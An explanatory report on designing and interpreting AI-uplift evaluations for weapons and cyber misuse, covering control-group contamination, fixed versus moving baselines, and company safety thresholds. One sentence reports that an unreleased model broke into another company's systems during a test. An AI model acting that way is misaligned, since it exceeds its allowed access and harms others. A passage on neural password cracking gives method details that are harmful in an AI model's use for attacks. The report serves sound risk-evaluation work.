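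The control group also had help from an expert, who gave participants in either group brief guidance when they got stuck so that they could continue. The final success rate of 60 percent therefore partly reflects help that an internet-only baseline is meant to exclude. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is not a reliable estimate of what people can do alone.

Anthropic saw something similar in a 2024 laboratory pilot, in which eight people carried out basic procedures with or without Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so the pilot could not show any uplift. The results suggested that beginners can learn some laboratory skills without a teacher.

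Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few or none of the control group can complete. They suggest making an easy task harder by limiting the time or supplying incomplete or mislabelled materials. Harder tasks would avoid the ceiling effect but risk the floor effect that weakened Active Site's trial. They could also exaggerate uplift if researchers add obstacles that AI is good at overcoming and that a real attacker would not face. The difficulty should come from the threat the researchers want to study.

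A better remedy is their proposal to divide a procedure into segments and let everyone attempt each one, including people who failed the previous one. Researchers could then find where AI helps, even if almost everyone passes or fails the whole procedure. Active Site's analysis of individual steps gave some of this information, but most participants never reached the later steps.

### Help with making a plan and with improving one

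Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon, published in July 2026, is the largest of the planning trials, with 527 participants. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and distinguishes between how AI might help someone write a plan from scratch ("generative uplift") and how it might help them improve an existing one ("revisionist uplift").

Gupta and colleagues divided the participants in each field into three groups of 35 to 49 people. The first group planned without AI on one day and revised the plan with AI on a second day. The second group planned without AI and did not return, and the third planned with AI from the start. They measured generative uplift by comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. They measured revisionist uplift by comparing the first group's second-day plans with its own first-day plans.

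Revisionist uplift is measured by comparing plans before and after revision with AI, but nobody revised a plan without AI. Part of any gain on the second day could therefore come from extra time and a fresh look. Asking the second group to come back and revise with only a search engine would have separated those effects from the effect of AI.

Amazon's rule for material uplift gives some protection against this problem. It requires a significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale in both kinds of planning, and a gain that came only from the second day would not appear in the comparison of plans written from scratch. The model met the rule for radiological plans but not for biological, nuclear or chemical ones. In the chemical field, it appeared to help people revise the practical side of their plans, such as avoiding detection, but not the science. The extra day might account for that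 result.

The researchers also used a Bonferroni correction, the kind of adjustment disputed in OpenAI's trial. Together with the minimum size, this correction makes a positive finding more convincing and a negative one less so. The study found no material uplift in biology by this strict standard, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

The study also shows why rating a model's answers is a poor substitute for a control group. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69 percent of the chemical cases they sampled and 68 percent of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift over the internet. Good instructions help little if people can find equally good ones with a search engine or cannot use them.

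Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filters before releasing it more widely. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The original result therefore applies to a version that the public did not get.

### Should trials test novices or experts?

Most of these studies tested novices, and critics argue that experts matter more. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If companies wait until a trial shows that novices can succeed, experts may already have had dangerous help for some time. Past attackers have also included trained people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 letter attacks in the United States to a senior biodefence researcher.

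Novices, however, far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people without biological training and 200,000 biologists with doctorates, and one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass deaths. There would be 300 such novices and, on average, 0.2 such experts. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risks.

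This argument depends on novices having some chance of success, because otherwise their numbers add nothing to the risk. In Active Site's trial, about 6 percent completed simplified tasks in an already equipped laboratory, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Their chance of completing a real attack would be far lower. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than others to want to cause harm and that both groups would do equal damage if they succeeded, though an expert might do much more.

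The two positions are compatible if trials with experts are used to give earlier warning and trials with novices are used to show when the number of capable attackers might rise sharply. METR's article calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, partly because they will take time to develop. Anthropic's assessments have already shifted toward experts. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training, so it still has to assess whether the model can replace or speed up experts.

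Trials with experts are harder to run. One expert may have finished a doctorate last year while another has 20 years of experience, so small groups may differ in skill before the trial starts. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of them starting with AI. Each expert's results with AI can then be compared with their own results without it, and the effects of practice cancel out on average.

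Trials with experts also need a different control group. A working biologist already has trained colleagues, specialist software and a laboratory, and can email the scientist who wrote a paper. Taking these away would make AI look more useful to experts than it is. A search engine may be a reasonable stand-in for what a lone novice has without AI, but a trial with experts should let both groups use everything they normally work with and give only one group AI.

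## Should earlier AI systems count as part of the baseline?

Whether to count earlier AI systems as part of the baseline depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to release one more model needs to know what that model adds to the AI systems that attackers already have. A government judging how much AI has helped attackers overall needs a comparison with a world that had little or no AI. AI companies' safety rules use both comparisons, sometimes in the same document. Researchers find the second comparison increasingly hard to make because so many people now use AI.

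### Keeping AI away from the control group

Search engines now show AI-written answers, which Active Site had to block during its laboratory trial. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 worried about this kind of contamination and about spillovers, in which people with AI pass on what they learn to people without it, for example in a shared classroom or laboratory. Both problems tend to get worse as a study becomes more realistic. A short task in a supervised room is easy to police, but it reveals little about an attacker who works on a plan for months. In a study that lasts for weeks, participants have more time to cheat and to talk to each other.

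The practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and scheduling the two groups at different times. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to using AI and researchers could exclude their data. Several wanted researchers to reward participants for following the rules instead of relying only on surveillance.

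### Why METR is changing its experiment

Blocking AI does not give researchers a no-AI baseline if people refuse to take part without it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it measured how much AI speeds up programmers. Studies of attackers may have it too, because they recruit people who are also used to working with AI.

In METR's first study, in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

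This time, returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and new ones took 4 percent less. Both margins of error include no effect. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing from the data. More programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who answered METR's survey said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

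Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. All ten take 120 hours without AI and 84 with it, a saving of 30 percent. If the programmer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up out of the study because they would be painful to do without it, the study finds no saving.

METR announced in February 2026 that it was working on changes to the design. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and tasks chosen by the researchers. The main reason was that programmers were reluctant to work without AI, but METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them choosier. METR also could not reliably measure how long a task took when someone ran several AI agents at once.

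In most trials of attackers, the researchers set the tasks, so participants cannot withhold any. They can still refuse to join, or give up when they learn that they will not have AI. One programmer in METR's study completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Counting people who give up as failures makes AI look more useful than it is.

Lack of practice could also make a control group in 2026 do worse than similar people would have done before AI, even if nobody cheats. People who searched the scientific literature every week in 2021 may do it less well after years of asking a chatbot. One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A weaker control group would exaggerate uplift, whereas contamination hides it.

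### How contamination changes the result

Suppose 40 percent of people succeed with AI and 20 percent succeed without it. The true ratio is 2.0. Now suppose a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment group does. The control group's success rate becomes

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%

and the measured ratio falls to 40 / 25 = 1.6. The same calculation for other levels of contamination gives:

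| Share of control group using AI | Control group's success rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| 10% | 22% | 18 points | 1.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 15 points | 1.6 |
| 50% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

The measured difference shrinks in proportion to the share of people who cheat. Researchers who know that share can correct for this by dividing the measured difference by the share who followed the rules. In the third row, 15 / 0.75 gives the true difference of 20 points. The correction works only if the people who cheated gained as much from AI as the treatment group did, and researchers rarely know exactly how many people cheated.

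Contamination also makes a real effect harder to detect. A trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the true difference of 20 points, but about 150 if a quarter of the control group used AI.

Excluding control participants who admit to using AI may not solve the problem, because they may differ from the rest. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a control group would succeed without AI, and the 25 who use it anyway would all have failed without it. Excluding those 25 leaves 20 successes among 75 people, a success rate of 27 percent instead of 20. If 40 percent of the AI group succeeds, the ratio of the two groups' success rates is then 1.5 instead of 2.0.

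### Fixed and moving baselines

AI use in the control group, which these calculations treat as a mistake, can be realistic. If a quarter of real attackers would use an existing AI system anyway, then a quarter of a realistic control group would too. A company could use that group's 25 percent success rate as the baseline for measuring what a new model adds, but not for measuring what AI as a whole has added.

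With a fixed baseline, evaluators compare every model with the tools available in a chosen year. With a moving baseline, they compare each model with whatever is available when it comes out, including older AI systems and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic used a moving baseline when it compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, as did Amazon when it compared Nova Premier with Nova Pro.

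A moving baseline, one that includes earlier AI systems, can hide a large change that happens in small steps. Suppose 10 percent of attackers succeed without AI, and each of four generations of models multiplies the success rate by 1.3. About 29 percent of attackers then succeed with the fourth generation, but comparing each generation only with the one before it never shows more than a 1.3-fold increase.

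| Generation | Success rate | Ratio to the previous generation | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0% | | |
| First | 13.0% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 16.9% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Third | 22.0% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 28.6% | 1.3 | 2.9 |

If a company's rule requires stronger safeguards once a model doubles attackers' success, a fixed baseline triggers the rule at the third generation, but a moving baseline never does, even though attackers end up succeeding almost three times as often. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem.

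Each step may also be too small for a trial to detect. Researchers would need about 1,800 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 10 to 13 percent, but fewer than 70 per group for the full rise from 10 to 28.6 percent. A trial of typical size, with about 110 participants in total, could therefore miss all four steps and still detect their combined effect.

In principle, researchers could recover the long-term change by multiplying the four ratios, but the errors would multiply too. If each ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.2 in either direction, their product of 2.9 could plausibly be anything from 2.0 to 4.1. The four studies would also have to use similar people and the same tasks. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that repeating a study with the same group only six months later makes a poor comparison, because people have become more familiar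 with AI by then.

### The case for a moving baseline

A moving baseline shows how much difference a company can make by withholding a model. Suppose 10 percent of attackers succeed without AI, 25 percent succeed with the best open-weight model, and 28 percent would succeed with a new commercial model. Attackers with the new model would be 2.8 times as likely to succeed as those without AI, but withholding it would lower their success rate by only 3 percentage points because they already have the open-weight model.

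The argument for counting earlier AI systems in the baseline is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. It is weaker for a competitor's commercial model, because that model may refuse dangerous requests and its owner can improve the safeguards or withdraw it. A fair baseline would therefore count only the help attackers can actually get from a competitor's model, which may be much less than the model provides when tested without safeguards.

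A moving baseline is also easier to reproduce, because researchers can give a control group the AI that people use today but can't recreate the internet or people's habits of 2021. But a commercial model can change during a study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If the control group uses an older AI model, its developer has to keep that version unchanged until the study ends.

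### The case for a fixed baseline

The main argument for a fixed baseline is that a moving one lets each company use its competitors' models to excuse its own. Suppose three companies each offer a model that raises attackers' success rate from 10 to 28 percent. Each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would switch to one of the other two. Under a moving baseline, no company would be held responsible, even though 18 more of every 100 attacks succeed than if none of the models were available.

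The result also depends on the order of release. The first company's model has a ratio of 2.8, but an identical model released a month later has a ratio of 1.0. A rule based on the moving ratio would put the whole burden on the first company and reward the others for waiting. A company could also lower the measured risk of its next model by releasing a slightly weaker one first, unless the rule excludes a company's own earlier models from the baseline.

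A fixed baseline avoids these problems but becomes less informative over time. Once every leading model far exceeds the tools of 2021, the comparison no longer helps decide which models need extra safeguards. A fixed baseline can also lead evaluators to attribute other progress to AI. An attacker in 2026 has newer conventional software, more published research and more instructional videos than one in 2021, so some of the improvement since then would have happened without AI.

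Evaluators can use both baselines because they inform different decisions. Comparison with the fixed baseline, which excludes AI, shows whether AI has made attackers dangerous enough to justify strong safeguards, while comparison with the moving baseline, which includes earlier AI systems, shows how much a single company's safeguards can achieve. A company is mistaken if it treats a small increase over the moving baseline as evidence that the total risk is small.

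### What the companies' rules compare with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, contains the clearest example of a fixed baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This baseline excludes every modern chatbot, including OpenAI's own, because ChatGPT did not appear until 2022. A new model could therefore reach the threshold even if it helped novices no more than its predecessor did.

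The same document sets no baseline year for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" in that category if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks. If an earlier model has already removed a bottleneck, a later model with the same ability arguably doesn't remove an existing one. OpenAI could prevent that reading by adding a baseline year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses a fixed baseline, but a later one that includes AI. One of its thresholds applies if a well-funded team developing a new chemical or biological weapon could use a model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means. AI progress between 2021 and 2023 therefore counts towards OpenAI's threshold for known weapons but not towards Anthropic's for new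 ones.

A METR template for companies whose models trail the leaders uses a still later date. Its example treats a model as safe enough to release if, among other conditions, the model's general abilities are below those of the best models of early 2024. The reasoning appears to be that a model weaker than AI already in use is unlikely to cause a new catastrophe. This argument concerns safety and does not measure uplift. It would fail if the older models had already made attacks easier but the damage had not yet appeared.

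| Rule | What it compares with | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical weapons | Available tools | 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks ("High") | "Existing bottlenecks" | None |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks ("Critical") | No comparison | None |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A world with the best AI models of that year | 2023 |
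| METR's template | The best AI models of that time, and human experts | Early 2024 |

The "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks avoids the problem by describing an ability in absolute terms. A model can reach it by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet this threshold. Such a judgement requires no control group, and a rival's release cannot change it. But the threshold does not show how much attackers would gain, because some of them may already have the same ability.

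The Amazon and Microsoft baselines that Williams and colleagues describe have no date, so both change as new tools appear. Microsoft's baseline changes faster because it includes AI models.

OpenAI may soon change its wording. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considered its framework outdated, partly because Astra might reach the critical level and partly because an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during a test. If OpenAI replaces 2021 with a later baseline year, the same model will show less uplift without being any safer.

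### When a rival releases a similar model

Even a company with a fixed baseline can let rivals' behaviour affect its safeguards. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but it also considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

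The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it does not set a minimum level of protection. If every company had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were slightly better than those of the least careful one. The condition about overall risk offers more protection if OpenAI applies it strictly, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check because it depends on estimates of what attackers would do with each model.

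Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of others from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but wanted to be prepared.

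The change is smaller than it may seem. Earlier versions also warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the revision. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about such limits is better than keeping promises a company will not honour. That is a good argument for changing the text, but it does not settle whether the new commitments are strong enough. GovAI thinks the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react.

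The new policy restricts arguments based on marginal risk. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and it promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to justify continuing, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. When the argument plays a major role, the company's board and an independent trust that oversees the company must approve the report. Anthropic can still use a moving baseline under these rules, but it is harder to do so without also publishing the absolute risk.

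Anthropic also has commitments that become stricter when competitors behave well. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing highly capable AI, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk. Neither commitment applies in the difficult situation between these two, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

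### Public information in the law

Companies' choices of baseline can influence legislation. GovAI reports that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, and that such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53 excludes foundation models, its term for general-purpose AI models, from the baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk makes an exception for information from a model if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore cannot claim the exception by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, and an AI summary in a search engine presumably would not count either.

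The exception still allows the baseline to move, because it sets no cutoff date. If someone publishes a laboratory guide written with AI, the guide becomes a public source, and later models can repeat it without adding to the risk as the law defines it. The exception also covers only information, and a model that breaks into a network or corrects a user's mistakes gives help that a web page cannot, even if every fact it uses is public.

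OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, uses one baseline without a date and one with a date. It places a model in the lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". The second tier compares the model with tools available in 2021.

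Now that search engines give AI answers, a new model could fit the descriptions of both OpenAI's lowest tier and its second. It might add very little to a 2026 search engine and still help a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did. It is safer to apply the higher tier, since otherwise every improvement in AI search would make new models look less dangerous. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by specifying 2021 search engines in the lowest tier.

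## What baseline should a dangerous-capability evaluation require?

A dangerous-capability evaluation needs at least two baselines: what the attackers in question could do without AI, and what specialists can do with well-tuned conventional tools. The first is used to measure how much AI helps those attackers, and the second to check whether AI makes new attacks possible. Published guidelines consistently recommend that researchers state what they compare AI with, but they conflict on how much statistical evidence a finding needs.

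### Choosing a baseline for each question

The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A government defending a power grid against foreign intelligence services mainly needs to know whether AI allows attacks that were impossible before. A bank facing thousands of small-time fraudsters needs to know whether AI lets unskilled people do a specialist's work.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Who uses the AI | What to compare the result with |
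|---|---|---|
| Does AI make new attacks possible? | Specialists, with the best AI system available | The strongest conventional tools, tuned by specialists, and the best human experts |
| Can unskilled people now do specialists' work? | Novices | Similar novices with the tools they could find and operate |
| Can specialists attack more cheaply or more often? | Specialists | Similar specialists with their normal tools, colleagues and budget |

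Paskov and colleagues separate two terms that other researchers often mix. They use "control condition" for what people without AI receive in a particular experiment, and "baseline" for a reference point that helps readers interpret results across studies or over time. The distinction is useful because an evaluation can have one control group and several reference points. For example, an evaluator could randomly assign novices to work with or without AI, then compare both groups' scores with a specialist's score on the same tasks. The comparison with the specialist would show how close the novices came to expert performance, but not how much AI helped them.

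### The case for the strongest tuned tool

AI has extended what attackers can do if it beats the strongest conventional tool on an equal budget after a specialist has tuned that tool well. AI that beats a tuned tool will almost always beat the same tool in its default settings, so the result also covers that weaker comparison.

With this baseline, evaluators also do not have to guess how skilled real attackers are or which software they use. Other researchers can repeat the test using the same tool and settings.

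In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) showed how much a well-chosen baseline can change a result. They re-examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that classifies short pieces of source code as vulnerable or safe. On the same data, they trained a simple statistical classifier that looked for short sequences of code symbols and ignored how they fitted together. When both raised false alarms on 2.9 percent of the safe code, the simple classifier found 96.3 percent of the vulnerable pieces, compared with 81.8 percent for VulDeePecker.

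The comparison also exposed a fault in the test data. Memory blocks of certain sizes appeared almost only in safe code, so a detection tool could score well by using the sizes without learning what makes code vulnerable. Arp and colleagues think VulDeePecker relied on such accidental clues.

Their second example was Kitsune, a detector of network attacks that calculates 115 measurements for each packet and passes them through a group of neural networks. The alternative counted packets over 10 seconds and raised an alarm if the number was unusually high or low. With false alarms on 0.1 percent of harmless packets, the packet counter caught 99.6 percent of the malicious ones and Kitsune caught 88.2 percent. The attack in the recording was so conspicuous that the test could not show that a complicated detector was needed. Arp and colleagues did not conclude that counting packets would work on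 a real network.

VulDeePecker and Kitsune are tools for defenders, but a missing baseline can inflate claims about attack tools in the same way. Arp and colleagues list inappropriate baselines among ten common pitfalls of machine learning in security. The updated version of their study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), reports this pitfall in six of the 30 papers they reviewed from leading security conferences (20 percent), not counting papers in which it was only partly present.

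The 20 percent figure is a rough guide, because Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random. It probably understates the problem examined here. They defined the pitfall as having no baseline methods or too few, so a paper that ran a good conventional tool with poor settings might have passed.

Nobody can be sure which non-AI tool is the strongest. Cryptographers described the classical attack Guess + Verify in 2019, but it became a practical baseline for AI attacks only after someone wrote an efficient version. An evaluation can realistically require the strongest tool that a competent specialist can set up in a stated amount of time.

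### The case against using it alone

Many attackers cannot tune a tool, so comparing AI with a tuned tool can hide most of what they gain from AI. In the earlier invented example, AI succeeded 30 percent of the time, a tuned tool 27 percent and the same tool in its default settings 15 percent. Suppose 1,000 attackers have one target each and can all run the AI, but only 50 are specialists who can tune the tool. In total, the 1,000 attackers succeed 156 times without AI and 300 times with it.

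Password research offers a real example of software that replaces a specialist's skill. In *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength via Deep Learning*, Pasquini, Cianfriglia and colleagues (2020) point out that professional password crackers refine their wordlists and rules over years of practice. Most researchers use ready-made lists and rules instead, so they overestimate how well passwords resist attack.

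Pasquini and colleagues tried to automate the professionals' judgement. A standard cracking program applies every rule to every word, although people do not alter all words in the same way. They may add digits to a name, for example, but they rarely repeat a long word. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate how likely a rule r is to turn a word w into a real password:

π(w, r) = P(r(w) ∈ X)

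where r(w) is the guess that the rule produces and X is the set of passwords under attack. For training data, they ran an ordinary attack on about 400 million leaked passwords and recorded which combinations of word and rule matched one. In a new attack, their program applies a rule to a word only if

π(w, r) > 1 − β

where β is a setting between 0 and 1 that represents the attacker's budget. At β = 1, the program applies every rule, as a standard cracker does. A low β keeps only the most promising guesses, which suits an attacker who faces a slow hash function.

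At β = 0.5, the network typically kept 10 to 15 percent of the rules for each word, and the attack still matched almost as many passwords as a standard attack using every rule. A wordlist of 14.3 million passwords and a set of 3,120 rules produce up to 45 billion guesses. At 10,000 guesses per second, the standard attack would take about 52 days, while trying only the selected guesses would take five to eight days.

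The program also adapts during an attack by adding each password it cracks to its wordlist. In one test, a small wordlist of 184,389 passwords matched about 15 percent of the target set without this feature and about 80 percent with it, although the adaptive attack also made many more guesses. A much larger wordlist matched over 80 percent even without the feature. A beginner who picks a poor wordlist therefore loses much less with this program than with a standard one.

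Pasquini and colleagues tested the complete method with four wordlists and three rule sets. It generally matched more passwords than a standard attack with the same list and rules, and needed fewer guesses on average. They also compared it with a nearly ideal wordlist, made from one half of a leak and used to attack the other half. The method matched about as many passwords as this list on one leak but fewer on another, from a Chinese video site. These comparisons do not show how close the method comes to a human professional.

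The neural network chooses among rules that conventional password crackers already use, so a specialist who chose equally well could make similar guesses without it. It would give that specialist little except speed, but it gives a novice much of the benefit of a skill that normally takes years to learn. Automating a scarce skill is itself uplift because it lets more people carry out an effective attack.

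Researchers can also use the program as a stand-in for a specialist when they test newer AI password guessers, but it contains a neural network, so it can't serve as a non-AI baseline. For a non-AI baseline, they could combine several well-configured conventional tools, which together performed nearly as well as professional password crackers in the study by Ur and colleagues.

Novices can also draw on specialists' skill without AI. If a specialist publishes a good set of rules, anyone can download it, so a realistic baseline for novices should include it. Pasquini and colleagues note that public rule sets are often worse than the private ones experts use, so publication reduces experts' advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

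The main weakness of a realistic-attacker baseline is that somebody has to decide what is realistic. If researchers underestimate what novices can find and use, they will exaggerate the uplift. A company could also choose its attacker to make the uplift look smaller, for example by assuming that anyone dangerous already has expert help. A result against the strongest tuned tool does not depend on this judgement, so it is worth reporting too.

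### Reporting several baselines together

Evaluators can use both approaches. In the invented example, they could report that AI raises novices' success rate from 15 to 30 percent and specialists' from 27 to 30 percent. Readers could then see that AI mainly increases the number of capable attackers and barely improves the best attacks.

Each baseline should represent a specific type of attacker with stated skills, money, time and tools. Otherwise, a company with a long list of baselines can put the most convenient one in its headline. In the phishing experiment, AI did 350 percent better than a control group and equaled human experts, so two accurate summaries of the same result could give very different impressions. Evaluators can limit this problem by choosing the main comparison before they see any results.

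One objection is cost. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to find the 527 participants in its study of weapons planning, and experts rated each plan four to six times. Specialists are especially expensive to recruit. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about using law students in a study of legal work because practising lawyers charged too much.

The extra work depends on the type of baseline. In a comparison between two programs, tuning the baseline takes some computing and an expert's time, which is little compared with developing an AI system. In a trial with people, a second control group can be compared with the same AI group, so at 100 people per group the study needs 300 participants instead of 200. Testing a second kind of attacker, such as specialists, requires more participants because they need their own AI group as well as their own control group.

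Vaccaro and colleagues suggest saving money by predicting uplift from a model's scores on cheaper automated tests. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crossed a danger threshold. This could work once there are enough trials to show which automated scores predict uplift. But only five of the nine public studies in their review reported results that could be expressed as a ratio, and those five used different tasks, so a formula based on them would be little better than a guess.

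Another objection is that detailed reports could help attackers. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns. Companies also withhold facts that seem harmless. One interviewee complained that companies' reports on their models often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

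Most of the information readers need is safe to publish. Gupta and colleagues published the imaginary attacker's budget, the participants' qualifications, the group sizes and the scoring rules, none of which would help someone carry out an attack. The settings of a tuned attack tool can be more sensitive. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure register where independent reviewers examine a study's methods before it begins. The same reviewers could check the settings and confirm publicly that the tool was well prepared, without releasing the settings themselves.

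### What published guidance asks for

Most guidance covers either comparisons between programs or trials with people. Arp and colleagues, who deal with programs, advise researchers to test simple models as well as complex ones and to check whether methods without machine learning would also work. They recommend software that selects and adjusts models automatically as a minimum standard for a new method to beat, but stress that it cannot replace an experienced analyst. In their VulDeePecker test, such software found 89.4 percent of the vulnerable code, better than the neural network but worse than the simple classifier they had chosen themselves.

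For trials, Vaccaro and colleagues ask for three conditions: people working with ordinary resources such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only condition shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answers. To measure this, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second ratio,

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

where HAI and H are again the scores of people with and without AI, and AI is the score of the model alone. If S is below 1, the combination did worse than the better of its two parts.

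In the molecular biology test by Zhang and colleagues, S was about 0.5, because the best model alone scored almost twice as high as the novices who used AI. Without the AI-only condition, the results would not have shown how much more a practised user might gain.

Interviewees in Paskov and colleagues' study recommended standard sets of control conditions for common settings, such as academic research. Researchers studying attackers could agree on similar sets. A standard novice, for example, might have a certain search engine, a list of free software, a fixed number of hours and a small budget. Results from different companies would then be easier to compare.

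Amazon's criteria, developed by Gupta and colleagues, are the most specific about the attacker. They set minimum and maximum qualifications for participants, and each participant gets a roughly one-page description of the attacker. Researchers must also define the stages of the attack and the scoring rules before collecting data.

Amazon's final verdict requires three conditions besides the material uplift described earlier. Experts must rate at least 10 percent of the sampled conversations as expert-level instruction, more than 70 percent of the plans made with AI must involve practical scientific instructions from the model, and the estimated chance of success must exceed a threshold based on historical attacks. These conditions reduce false alarms, but they suit chatbots better than agents. An agent that did a task itself could help an attacker greatly while giving few instructions, so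 it might not meet the first two conditions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines and a template for stating results. Under the template, researchers state the participants, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its margin of error, the comparison and the length of the study. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could be summarized as follows: over eight weeks, novices with access to mid-2025 models had a success rate of 5.2 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for novices with internet access alone. A headline that omits the comparison does not fit the template. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

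The same paper explains that the STREAM standard for chemical and biological evaluations covers automated tests but excludes randomised trials. According to Gupta and colleagues, STREAM's developers found that no company's model report met all their criteria. Gupta and colleagues also cite 2025 guidance on misuse from NIST, the US standards agency, that evaluations should imitate the conditions in which people are expected to use a model. The checklist for human baselines by Wei, Paskov and colleagues is relevant when evaluators compare AI with experts instead of running a trial.

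| Guidance | Comparison it asks for | Rule for judging the result |
|---|---|---|
| Arp and colleagues | Earlier methods, simple models and methods without machine learning | Suitable measures for the task |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People alone, AI alone and people with AI | A 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect |
| Paskov and colleagues | A stated comparison that fits the decision | None |
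| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | A stated alternative to AI access | A threshold of 0.005 for new claims |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with a search engine | A threshold of 0.05 after correction, and a gain of at least a tenth of the scale |

The guides for trials differ, but each requires researchers to state exactly what AI is compared with and to settle their main choices before seeing the results.

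### How much evidence is enough?

The guidance conflicts most sharply on statistical significance. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the usual 5 percent threshold but want studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. They consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm, so they warn against strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni.

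The 33 guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false findings in a young field can set bad precedents. Gupta and colleagues use 0.05 but apply the Bonferroni correction. Their published list contains 29 scores for a biological attack plan with five stages. Correcting for all 29 would lower the threshold to about 0.0017, which is stricter than the guidelines' threshold.

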